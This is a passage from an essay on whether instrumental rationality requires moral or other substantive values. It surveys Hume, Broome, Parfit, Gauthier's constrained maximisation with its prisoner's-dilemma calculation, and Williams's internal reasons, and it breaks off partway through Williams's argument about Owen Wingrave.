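# Does Instrumental Rationality Require Moral or Other Substantive Values?

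## What instrumental rationality is and what the question asks

Instrumental rationality is taking what one believes to be the means to one's ends, or giving up the ends. A student who wants a degree and enrols shows it, and so does one who learns what the degree costs and drops the plan. Nearly all philosophers count it as part of being rational. Some hold that it is all there is to acting rationally, a view usually called Humean after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Immanuel Kant, writing later in the same century, held that reason also binds every rational agent to the moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains why the disagreement matters. Acting morally may sometimes serve none of a person's ends, and if instrumental rationality is all there is to acting rationally, that person can refuse to act morally without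 being irrational.

The question is whether an agent who is good at taking means to ends must also care about particular things, such as its own future or other people, to be rational. Many people who care nothing for others are unkind, and many who care nothing for their own future suffer for it, but that does not settle whether they are also making a mistake in reasoning or willing.

### Means-end coherence

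A man is in an upstairs room of a hotel that he knows is on fire. He intends to go on living, and he believes that he will live only if he jumps into the canal below. Yet he sits on the windowsill singing and does not intend to jump.

This man is means-end incoherent, which means that he intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary to it, and does not intend the means. A person who avoids this combination is means-end coherent. An observer can tell what has gone wrong with the man without having any view on whether his life is worth living.

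The definition applies only to means that the agent believes necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there can coherently decline to fly, since she may be planning to go by sea. The agent must also believe that the means will not come about unless she intends it. John Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives the example of the Queen, who intends to catch a plane and believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. She need not intend to be awake at six if she will be up at five anyway to feed the corgis. Finally, the agent must believe that she has to form the intention now. A new doctoral student, for example, can wait until the day comes to form the intention to file her final paperwork. Cases that meet all these conditions may be rare, as Joseph Raz has noted. The man on the windowsill meets them,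 provided he believes that he has to form the intention to jump now.

One might still doubt that he really intends to live. In *Rationality, reasons, and rules*, Brad Hooker (2022) describes a driver whose only goal is to get home by the quickest route and who knowingly turns the wrong way. Most of us would suspect that the driver had some other goal or had not realised where the turn led, because otherwise his action is barely intelligible. But Hooker thinks that people do behave like this. He gives the example of wanting to impress someone, knowing that bragging will not impress them, and bragging anyway in order to impress them.

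### Wide and narrow scope

What does rationality require of the man in the hotel? The obvious answer is that it requires him to intend to jump. That answer sounds fine when the end is survival and much less fine when the end is a bad one. Suppose that a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He does not intend to kill his rival. He is incoherent in just the way that the man in the hotel is, and there are two ways to state the requirement that he violates:

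- Narrow scope: if you intend an end, and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if you intend an end, and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend the means).

The difference lies in how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs. On the narrow reading, the politician already satisfies the "if" clause, so rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, as it is natural to think, then he ought to intend the killing merely because he has resolved to keep his job. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most reject it. Broome says that adopting an end does not create a reason to pursue it, since the end may be pointless, stupid or harmful.

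On the wide reading, the requirement covers the whole combination, so the politician can comply in three ways. He can intend to kill his rival, give up his intention to stay in power, or revise his belief that the killing is necessary. It does not follow that he ought to intend to kill his rival. That conclusion would require inferring "you have reason to do Y" from "you have reason (to do Y if X)" and "X", and Broome points out that the parallel inference with necessity is a well-known fallacy. For example, it is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. From this and the fact that Tom is a bachelor, it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

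The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out problems for the wide reading. Suppose that the politician can give up neither his end nor his belief. Then he can comply only by intending the killing. If people ought to take whatever means are necessary to doing what they ought, the unwelcome conclusion that he ought to intend the killing follows again. Defenders of the wide reading can deny that "ought" always passes from ends to means. Or they can follow Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, who argues that the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern oneself and lapses where a person can no longer revise an end. Another objection is that the wide reading treats the three ways of complying alike, although dropping an awkward belief about means just to restore coherence seems less rational than dropping the end or taking the means.

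These objections are serious, but they do little to resolve the difficulty with the narrow reading. Its defenders can avoid concluding that the politician ought to intend a murder only by denying that a requirement of rationality implies an "ought". That separates rationality from what people ought to do even more sharply than the wide reading does.

### Reasons and rationality

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act or attitude, whether or not it moves the agent. What a person has most reason to do can differ from what it would be coherent for them to do, most plainly when they are ignorant of relevant facts. Derek Parfit (2001) gives an example in *Rationality and Reasons*. If he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he only thinks he has a reason to. Similarly, if some dangerous treatment would save your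 life and you do not know this, you have most reason to take it, but taking it would be irrational.

In *Practical reason*, Broome draws from cases like this the general principle that how rational a person is depends only on the person's mind. Suppose that you ought to insure your house. You fill in the form and pay the premium, but a clause you never read excludes houses with cedar shingle roofs, and yours has one. There is never a fire and you never find out. Your mind is exactly as it would have been if the policy had covered your house, so you are just as rational, even though you have failed to do what you ought to have done.

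The gap can also arise when the agent makes no mistake of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that intending to press a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his intentions, beliefs and desires may fit together perfectly. Whether he ought to press it depends on where reasons come from. According to desire-based theories, all reasons for acting come from the agent's present desires, either as they are or as they would be after informed deliberation. A simple theory of this kind implies that the madman ought to press the button. According to value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving, and a nuclear war is presumably neither good nor worth achieving.

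One argument uses means-end coherence to decide between these theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reconstructs it, the argument starts from the claim that it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends. It then treats this irrationality as a failure to respond to reasons, and concludes that a person's reasons depend on their ends. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall rejected the middle step. The politician who will neither kill his rival nor give up power is at odds with himself, which explains what is wrong with him without supposing that he is also ignoring a reason to kill. If Darwall is right, everyone can agree that means-end incoherence is irrational and still disagree about whether any ends are worth having.

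A further question is whether anyone has reason to be coherent. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome compares rationality with fashion. Fashion prescribes that men not wear bell-bottom trousers, but we can sensibly ask whether this gives any man a reason not to wear them, and we can ask the same about what rationality prescribes. Raz answered in 2005 that we have reason to be rational agents in general, because of the good we can achieve by being so, but may have no reason to satisfy a particular requirement on a particular occasion. Broome knew of no convincing argument on either side.

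### Procedural and substantive rationality

Parfit's distinction between procedural and substantive rationality helps explain what the two camps disagree about. Procedural rationality is deliberating in the right way, whatever one's aims are. Substantive rationality also involves caring about certain things, or having certain aims. Means-end coherence is procedural, since a person can achieve it with any aims. Parfit believed that only some aims are worth having, and that full rationality depends partly on which aims a person has.

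The economist Herbert Simon used the words "substantive" and "procedural" differently. Thorstad's *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* quotes passages in which Simon describes substantive rationality as the extent to which people choose appropriate courses of action, and procedural rationality as how effective their procedures for choosing are, given the limits of human cognition. Many recent philosophers instead contrast substantive rationality, meaning responding properly to reasons, with structural rationality, meaning coherence among a person's attitudes.

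Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, defend that recent contrast with an example that also shows why one might want the word "substantive". Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. The counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other purpose, and keeps her from better things. She also knows that she must keep track of the number as she goes, but she cannot be bothered to. Fogal and Worsnip identify two failures here: her project is pointless, and she does not intend the means to it. If she kept a careful tally, she would no longer be incoherent, but her project would still be pointless.

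A Humean will say that only the incoherence is a failure of *rationality*. Broome comes close to this view for a different reason. He thinks that "substantive rationality" is not a normal meaning of "rational". Suppose that you ought to turn left, but strong and misleading evidence has convinced you that you ought to turn right. If being rational meant doing what you ought, turning left would be rational, but people don't ordinarily use the word that way. The example counts against tying rationality to all the facts, but not against the account that Fogal and Worsnip find most promising, which ties substantive rationality to the reasons that a person's evidence supports. In their own example, someone sitting in a mechanic's garage has a glass of liquid that looks and smells like petrol. He believes that it is gin and tonic, and drinks it. His attitudes may be coherent, but most people would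 still call him irrational. This is good evidence that the ordinary word covers more than coherence, but weaker evidence that it covers a person's final ends, the things pursued for their own sake, because the drinker's mistake is about what is in the glass.

### Three claims and a test

The thesis that rationality requires values may mean any of three things, and arguments for one often pass for arguments for another.

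The boldest claim is that simply being an agent commits one to certain values. Kantian constructivists defend a version of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, they hold that the principles of practical reason bind us because we commit ourselves to them in willing anything at all. For Kant, those principles included both hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of their ends, and the categorical imperative, which applies whatever their ends. A more limited claim is that means-end coherence commits an agent to further values, so that anyone who consistently takes the means to their ends must also care about something else to remain consistent. The most modest claim is that full rationality, which may include much more than coherence, commits an agent to values.

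If agency alone brought commitments, every coherent agent would have them, including every fully rational one. But showing that a fully rational person cares about others would not show that an efficient, coherent and ruthless agent does. The more modest claim, about fully rational agents, also becomes trivially true if "fully rational" is defined to include having the right aims. A ruthless agent could then admit to being less than fully rational in that sense and keep its aims.

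The values at issue also differ in strength. Caring about one's own future pain is a weak commitment, which most people already have. Impartiality, giving the interests of others the same weight as one's own, is a very strong one. Hooker's view falls between them. He thinks there is something rationally defective about people who attach no importance to anyone else's worthwhile goals except as means to their own. But he does not think that rationality demands equal weight for everyone's goals, and he agrees that this demand would severely strain the idea of an individual agent. An argument that establishes one of these commitments therefore does not establish the stronger ones.

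A derivation of values from rationality succeeds only if its conclusion follows from its premises and it does not assume that conclusion. It assumes its conclusion if it has a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept. Suppose someone argues that rational agents respond to reasons, that the suffering of others gives everyone a reason to help, and that rational agents will therefore be moved to help. The conclusion follows, but a desire-based theorist who thinks that some people have no such reason will reject the premise about suffering, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. That premise may well be true, and so may the conclusion, but the value comes from the premise rather than from rationality. The same test applies to the other side. Someone who defines rationality as efficiency in reaching one's goals, and then concludes that it requires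 no particular goals, has assumed that conclusion in the definition.

Whether an argument works can depend on which premises its audience accepts. Hooker suggests that if rationality can require people to count their own future interests, even when they do not now care about them, it is not a much bigger step to say it can require them to give some weight to the interests of others. A prudent egoist accepts the premise about future interests but rejects the conclusion. Hooker's argument therefore does not assume its conclusion against the egoist, who has to explain why the step is bigger than it looks. Someone who cares only about the present moment, and sees no mistake in that, will not grant the premise.

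## The Humean view that reason requires no particular aims

If acting rationally only requires taking the means to one's ends, then people with cruel or ruinous ends may be making no mistake in reasoning. The best-known argument for a conclusion like this is in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was arguing against the old and popular idea that reason and passion struggle for control of a person and that virtuous people let reason win. He used "passions" to mean desires and aversions as well as emotions like anger and grief.

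### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reasoning by itself moves no one to act. He recognises two kinds of reasoning. One works out relations among ideas, as mathematics does, and the other draws on experience to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the total wouldn't matter to him if he wanted nothing. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we care about neither. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or repelled by it. Reasoning then extends that feeling to the thing's causes and effects, and so directs an impulse it did not produce.

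Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either. To hold back a desire, reason would have to push in the opposite direction, and anything that could do that could also produce an action on its own, which he has just argued reason cannot do. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

He then gives a second argument, which bears more directly on whether an aim can be irrational:

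1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood.
2. So something can be contrary to reason only if it represents the world and can therefore misrepresent it.
3. Passions do not represent anything.
4. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

To support the third step, Hume compares being angry to being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. A man's height is a fact about him and cannot be true or false of anything else, and Hume thinks the same goes for his anger.

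Hume's examples are deliberately extreme. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight unease, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater. The examples cover the two concerns that philosophers most often try to derive from rationality, since the first person cares nothing for others and the last two neglect their own good.

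Hume also explains why people think otherwise. He says some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them. Reasoning is calm too, so we mistake these desires for reason. On this view, when a man resists the urge to hit someone because he thinks of his children, one desire has outweighed another. If Hume is right about this, the common experience of reason seeming to overrule desire is no evidence against him.

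The comparison between anger and height is hard to accept as it stands. People are angry at someone and about something, and a man furious with his brother over a theft that never happened seems to have made a mistake. Hume would say the mistake is in the man's belief about the theft. In any case, a more cautious version of Hume's third step survives the objection, because a desire can be about something without purporting to describe it. Someone who wants rain tomorrow isn't mistaken if it stays dry, as someone who believes it will rain would be.

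The second step is weaker. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, argues that Hume tacitly assumes that theoretical rationality, the rationality of beliefs, is the only kind. Parfit objected that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and once the assumption is explicit, it is hard to see why someone who disagreed with Hume would grant it. Hume could reply, Hubin suggests, that an act is irrational just when the agent's beliefs about its effects are irrational, which would make practical rationality a form of theoretical rationality. Hubin thinks this reply fails because a gambler can bet irrationally even when his beliefs are rational. He may know that the results in a series are independent of one another and care only about winning, yet bet as though each result depended on the last.

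So one premise of Hume's argument comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kant, who held that reason does more than discover truths, would reject the second step. The conclusion may still be true, and most modern Humeans defend it in other ways.

### Whether Hume accepted even an instrumental requirement

Hume allows that we may loosely call a passion "unreasonable" in two cases. In one, the passion depends on a belief in something that does not exist, like a fear of vampires. In the other, the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. People often cite the second case as an instrumental requirement, but Hume immediately adds that in both cases the judgement, properly speaking, is unreasonable, not the passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who wants to get to Memphis and stays on a road because he falsely believes it goes there. On Hume's account, his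 belief is contrary to reason, but his intention to stay on the road is not.

Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have concluded that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason as a whole, including instrumental reason, though Kieran Setiya has argued against them. Some of Hume's wording supports the sceptical reading. He writes that his longing for a fruit stops if you convince him that it does not taste good, and that he becomes indifferent to an action once he discovers that it will not bring about what he wants. He describes what happens when people discover their mistakes, without mentioning any rule they would break by carrying on as before.

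On this reading, Hume struggles to fault the man on the windowsill of the burning hotel, because the man has no false beliefs. Yet Hume does fault the driver, whose attitudes are perfectly coherent and who may have had excellent evidence about the road. An account of instrumental rationality should fault the man and not the driver, which is a good reason to distinguish Hume's own view from the view now named after him.

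### The modern desire-based theory

According to the modern desire-based theory, someone who most wants to flourish but chooses her own ruin acts against her reasons, even if she has no false beliefs. Hume would not consider her choice contrary to reason, so the modern theory is more demanding than his in this respect. On both views, though, a person who wants ruin more than anything else has no reason to want something different.

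Defenders of the Humean view sometimes say that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality, but this claim is ambiguous. If it is about coherence, it is false. A woman who believes that she ought to apologise but does not intend to is incoherent, and so is a man who intends to spend Friday in both Leeds and Rome, knowing that he cannot do both. Neither has failed to intend a means. A Humean can accept this, because people can avoid both kinds of incoherence whatever they care about. If the claim is instead that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means, then nobody has any reason to do anything, because nothing supplies the reasons that would be passed on. Desire-based theorists have to add that desires supply them.

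Hubin defends a version of this view that he calls Neo-Humean. It concerns basic desires, those a person does not have because of some further desire. The desire for a drink of water is usually basic, and the desire to turn on the tap usually is not. The Neo-Humean admits that we can criticise even a basic desire for its effects. If a desire to stay up for the late show every night stops you achieving things that matter more to you, you have reason to get rid of it. But while you have the desire, it still counts in favour of watching the show. Hubin claims that no basic desire that one could possibly satisfy is "rationally impotent", meaning unable to make acting on it rational.

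The philosopher Richard Brandt had proposed a stricter test. He held that a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after repeatedly and vividly imagining the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. This seems right for some desires. For example, a novice investor who wants to buy shares in a company that is about to collapse would stop wanting them if she knew. Hubin replies that the shares are a bad buy because she wants to make money and they will lose money. This more basic desire explains the verdict without Brandt's test.

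He thinks failing the test means very little when no more basic desire is at stake. Suppose a man wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from. Or suppose a woman wants to spend her life with someone but would stop loving her partner if she saw a full record of every thought her partner has ever had. She will never see such a record, and it is hard to believe that she has no reason to stay just because seeing it would end her love. People can lose a desire because they are squeamish or insecure, and this does not discredit the desire.

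These cases are persuasive against Brandt, but they do not show that basic desires are beyond criticism. Desires could still have defects that do not depend on what a person would feel after imagining the facts, such as the arbitrariness that Parfit finds in some patterns of concern. The cases are also compatible with milder amendments to the desire-based theory, including Williams's, which allows sound deliberation to correct and extend what a person cares about.

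### Instrumentalism as the default

A Humean can try to shift the burden of proof rather than prove that no aims are irrational. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick observed that every theory of rationality includes the instrumental one. He called instrumental rationality the default theory, and said that it does not seem to need a justification, whereas every rival does. Nozick did not think it was the whole of rationality, but people who do can use his point. Even Elijah Millgram, who attacked instrumentalism in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), granted that it is a natural view, since it is hard to see what could support a practical conclusion other than some goal the person already has.

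Thomas Schmidt denies, with good reason, that there is any such asymmetry between instrumentalism and its rivals. All sides accept the instrumental requirement, but only instrumentalists hold that it is *all* that practical reason requires. The desire-based theory isn't common ground either, since a value-based theorist denies that the madman has any reason to press the button that would start his nuclear war. At most, the appeal to a default gives instrumentalists an advantage in simplicity, which would matter if the case for further requirements were no better than the case against.

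### Carroll's tortoise

James Dreier and Peter Railton have tried to show that the instrumental requirement has a status that other supposed requirements lack. Both adapt a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In it, Achilles presents a tortoise with two premises: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts both premises and asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles offers a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts that as well, and asks again. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise never draws the conclusion, because he is unwilling to reason from premises to conclusions, and no further premise can change that.

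Suppose a woman wants to be rid of her toothache and believes that she must ring the dentist. She does not intend to ring, because she never applies means-end reasoning to her ends. A friend might try to help by giving her another end, doing whatever instrumental rationality requires. But ringing the dentist is a means to this end too, so she still doesn't intend to ring, because she doesn't apply means-end reasoning to the new end either.

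Railton uses the puzzle to answer someone who asks "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" He thinks this person is asking whether compliance would serve her ends, and so is already committed to instrumental rationality. She cannot dismiss this commitment as one more optional end, because the toothache example shows that it could not function as one. She might reply that she regards instrumental rationality as a capacity she exercises on her ends. She can then ask why she ought to exercise it, and already having the capacity does not answer that question.

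Normally we can give someone a reason to act by pointing out that the act is a means to what she wants, but we can't do this with a person who will not reason from ends to means. Dreier draws the bolder conclusion that a person must accept instrumental rationality to be able to receive reasons at all, and that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

The first of these claims is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. A person may need a certain ability before any reason can influence her, yet her reasons may still come from something other than her desires. The same is true of belief. The tortoise cannot be argued into anything because he will not draw inferences, but it would be odd to conclude that the only ultimate reasons for belief come from inferring things from what one already believes. If the tortoise sees smoke pouring from a window, he has a reason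 to think there is a fire, whether or not he is willing to infer it.

Still, the puzzle shows that the instrumental requirement cannot depend on a desire to comply with it, while requirements of prudence and morality might depend on such a desire. Someone who is indifferent to her own future can come to act prudently if she acquires a desire to be prudent, provided that she takes means to her ends. No desire could do the same for the woman with the toothache. But if the instrumental requirement applies to people whether or not they want to comply, then at least one requirement of reason does not depend on what anyone wants, and it would be strange for a Humean to object to other requirements merely because they share that feature. *Practical Nihilism* describes a similar point from Korsgaard, who argues that any argument for accepting instrumental reasons can also lead us to accept categorical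 ones.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Even if reason requires no moral aims, it might require a good deal of moral conduct. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who makes agreements whenever it suits him, keeps them only when doing so benefits him, and thinks this is what being rational is. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to prove the Foole wrong on his own terms. He starts with an agent who wants only to maximise her own utility and doesn't care about the interests of the people she deals with. He hoped to generate morality "from the non-moral premises of rational choice", in words that the political philosopher Margaret Moore quotes. Such a derivation would not assume its conclusion.

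The difficult case for Gauthier is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post. Each prefers the other's goods to their own, and each must decide whether to send a parcel before knowing what the other has done. The best result for each is to receive a parcel and send nothing, which is worth 1. The worst is to send a parcel and receive nothing, which is worth 0. A completed swap is worth u'' to each and no swap is worth u', where 0 < u' < u'' < 1.

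| Your payoff | The other sends | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | u'' | 0 |
| You keep | 1 | u' |

Each of you does better by keeping your own parcel, whatever the other does. If you both reason this way, you each get u', although you could each have had u''.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever gives him the most, given what he expects others to do, so he keeps his parcel. A constrained maximiser sends hers if she believes that the other person is also a constrained maximiser and that the result will be nearly optimal and fair. With anyone else she acts like a straightforward maximiser, so she is not selfless and is only slightly open to exploitation. Gauthier adds that she won't accept every deal that is better for her than no deal, because if people knew she would, they would offer her terms barely worth accepting.

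Whether a rational agent would choose to be a straightforward or a constrained maximiser depends on whether people can tell the two apart. If nobody could, the straightforward maximiser would do better, because he would meet cooperative people just as often and take advantage of them every time. If everyone's character were transparent, he would do worse, because constrained maximisers would recognise him and keep their parcels. He would then get u' from everybody, while they would get u'' from one another.

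Real people lie in between. Gauthier calls them translucent, because others can judge their characters better than by guessing but not with certainty. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) lays out the calculation. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and complete the swap. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him while he recognises and exploits her. The calculation leaves out cases in which one constrained maximiser cheats another by mistake.

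Everyone can expect at least u' as a baseline. A constrained maximiser improves on it by u'' − u' when she completes a swap, which happens with probability rp. She loses all of it when someone exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected utility is therefore:

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximiser improves on the baseline by 1 − u' when he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq. His expected utility is:

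u' + rq(1 − u')

Constraint pays when the first amount is greater than the second. Subtracting u' from both and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives the condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what a cooperator gains. The second reflects the constrained maximiser's losses to cheats, and it grows as cheats become more common.

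Suppose that a swap is worth 2/3, no swap is worth 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term is then 2/3 divided by 1/3, which is 2, and the second is 1/6 divided by 1/6, which is 1. The threshold is therefore 3, so constrained maximisers do better only if successful recognition is more than three times as likely as exploitation. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward one about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser can expect about 0.38 and the straightforward one about 0.43, so the straightforward maximiser does better, as the Foole claims.

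The threshold also depends heavily on how many other people are constrained maximisers. With the same payoffs, it falls to about 2.1 if nine people in ten are, and rises to 11 if only one in ten is. A lone constrained maximiser in a population of cheats has nobody to cooperate with, and she loses whenever one of them fools her. Instrumental reasoning may therefore support honesty in a society that is already fairly honest without giving anyone a reason to be the first to be honest.

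Gauthier responds to the problem of detection by arguing that people ought to get better at it. If constraint is disadvantageous because we can't recognise cheats, he says, the real irrationality is our failure to learn how. That is sensible advice for potential victims, but it does nothing to persuade an unusually gifted liar. He has a high chance of exploiting others undetected, so he may well expect to gain more by continuing to lie.

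The formula also treats r as a fixed fact about other people, but if they are rational, they are choosing their dispositions too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for one rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational actors face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

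### A useful disposition and a rational act

Suppose the calculation comes out in favour of constraint. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes the argument as having two stages. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition because people who have it do better. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once you have it. Critics have mostly attacked the second stage. When you stand at the post office with your parcel, your reputation has already had its effect on the other person. Whether they send theirs no longer depends on what you do, and you would still do better by going home.

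Sugden argues in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that we cannot dismiss Gauthier by saying that it is by definition irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs can represent what a player would choose among the same outcomes if she were deciding alone, which would leave open how she should choose when other people are involved.

Sugden also thinks the standard theory has trouble with easier cases. Two footballers on the same team must both go left or both go right, without time to talk. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and none otherwise. Obviously they should go right. Yet if each asks only what he should do given what he expects the other to do, neither can find a decisive reason to go right, because it is best only if his teammate does the same. The difficulty disappears if they ask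 what *we* should do. Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a relative of this "team reasoning" and would extend it to cases like the footballers'. That makes it more plausible that cooperation is rational, but less clear that Gauthier has derived it from nothing but each individual's pursuit of her own ends.

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, explains Parfit's deeper objection using a self-interest theory, according to which the rational act is always the one that makes the agent's own life go best. If constrained people do better, it is rational on this theory to become constrained, but the constrained acts themselves are still irrational. These claims are consistent because acquiring a disposition is one act and manifesting it is another. In Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man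 opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational.

Gauthier replies that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that come from them. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. The principle has some appeal, since there is something odd about an ideally rational person who regularly and knowingly acts irrationally. The example of the drugged father doesn't quite refute it, because he has given up being rational, whereas the constrained maximiser deliberates clearly throughout.

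But Darwall shows that the principle needs a foundation that Gauthier may not be able to give it. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life go well, and assesses acts and dispositions against it separately, so there is no reason to expect the two assessments to match. To reject this, Gauthier has to start with an ideal of the rational person and derive from it which acts are rational. Darwall points out that this approach resembles Kant's and fits poorly with the idea that led Gauthier to utility maximisation. If constrained maximisation needs a Kantian picture of rational agency, it no longer shows what purely instrumental reasoning can achieve.

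Gauthier later changed his account, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). As MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, the aim of rational choice is that one's life go as well as possible, and the right way to deliberate is whichever best serves that aim. This need not mean choosing the best act on each occasion, but it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Keeping your side of the swap passes this test. You get 2/3, which is less than the 1 you could have got by cheating but more than the 1/3 you would have got without an agreement. Carrying out a costly threat after it has failed does not pass, because you would have been better off never making it.

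This is an improvement, because it no longer obliges a rational person to carry out disastrous threats. But it probably won't convince a defender of Parfit, who can ask why someone who has already agreed, and must now decide what to do with the parcel, should care how things would have gone if they had never agreed.

### Conduct without concern

Even if Gauthier's argument succeeded, it would leave out much of what most people mean by morality. The constrained maximiser sends her parcel because being the sort of person who sends it has served her well. She need not care whether the other person enjoys its contents, and if she could gain more by being a different sort of person, Gauthier's argument would give her no reason to stay as she is. She has therefore not acquired other people's good as a final end.

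She also has reason to constrain herself only towards people who can offer her enough in return. In the formula, the gain from cooperation is u'' − u', and the threshold rises without limit as that gain shrinks towards zero. If someone has nothing to offer, no degree of mutual recognition makes constraint rational. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality of this kind. A group strong enough to take what it wants from a weaker one may also have no reason to bargain with it, even though the weaker group most needs moral protection.

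## Williams's argument that reasons depend on what could motivate the agent

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought it false or confused to claim that someone has a reason to do or care about something whatever she wants. For example, someone might claim that Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who posts her parcel without caring about the person who will open it, has a reason to care anyway. The argument Williams (1979) gave for his view in *Internal and External Reasons* has shaped most of the later debate.

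Williams's view is a form of internalism about reasons, which holds that someone has a reason to act only if the act is suitably connected to what does or could motivate them. Externalists hold that people have some reasons regardless of their motives. Williams does not need Hume's premise that passions represent nothing, because he asks what must be true of a person for them to have a reason, whereas Hume asked whether a passion can be contrary to reason.

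### The motivational set and sound deliberation

Williams starts with a crude model, in which you have a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of your desires. He thinks this model is too lax about desires that rest on false beliefs and too narrow in most other respects.

Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, mixes the petrol with tonic, and drinks it. His desire and his belief explain what he did, just as they would if the bottle had contained gin. But Williams thinks it is more natural to say that the man had no reason to drink it and only thought he had, though he acted rationally relative to his false belief. If there is gin in the next room, the man may have a reason to go and get it without knowing that it is there.

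Williams uses the term "motivational set" for everything in a person that can move them to act. It includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and dispositions to value things. He stresses that none of this has to be selfish. A woman devoted to her neighbour's children can have reasons to help them that don't depend on any benefit to herself.

Williams understands deliberation just as broadly, and finding the means to an end is only one kind. A person can also work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or settle what would make for an entertaining evening when she knows only that she wants to be entertained. By imagining an outcome more vividly, she can lose her desire for it or acquire a new one. Williams admits there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he thinks a good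 theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness.

Williams writes in a 2001 postscript, quoted in Phan's *Are There Internal Reasons?* (2008), that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" from their motivational set to their doing it. Deliberation is sound when it is valid, imaginative and free of false beliefs. Williams compares the internalist to an imaginative and informed adviser who takes seriously the words "If I were you".

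Williams's view doesn't imply that people should do whatever they feel like, but it does imply that some people may have no reason to look after themselves. Suppose a man needs medicine and says he has no interest in his health. Williams thinks that when we tell such a man he has a reason to take it, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But if he really doesn't, his indifference rests on no false belief, and no amount of deliberation would end it, then he has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. Williams adds that these are strong assumptions and that we will seldom know them to be true.

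### Owen Wingrave

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and still say so after learning that nothing he cares about could lead him to do it. They would then be claiming that he has an external reason, one that holds whatever his motives.

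Williams's argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for the person to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain the action.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what they intentionally do.
3. Owen is supposed to have his external reason even though he has no motive to enlist. So the mere fact that he has it could not explain his enlisting. He would have to come to believe that he has it, and acquire a new motive in doing so.
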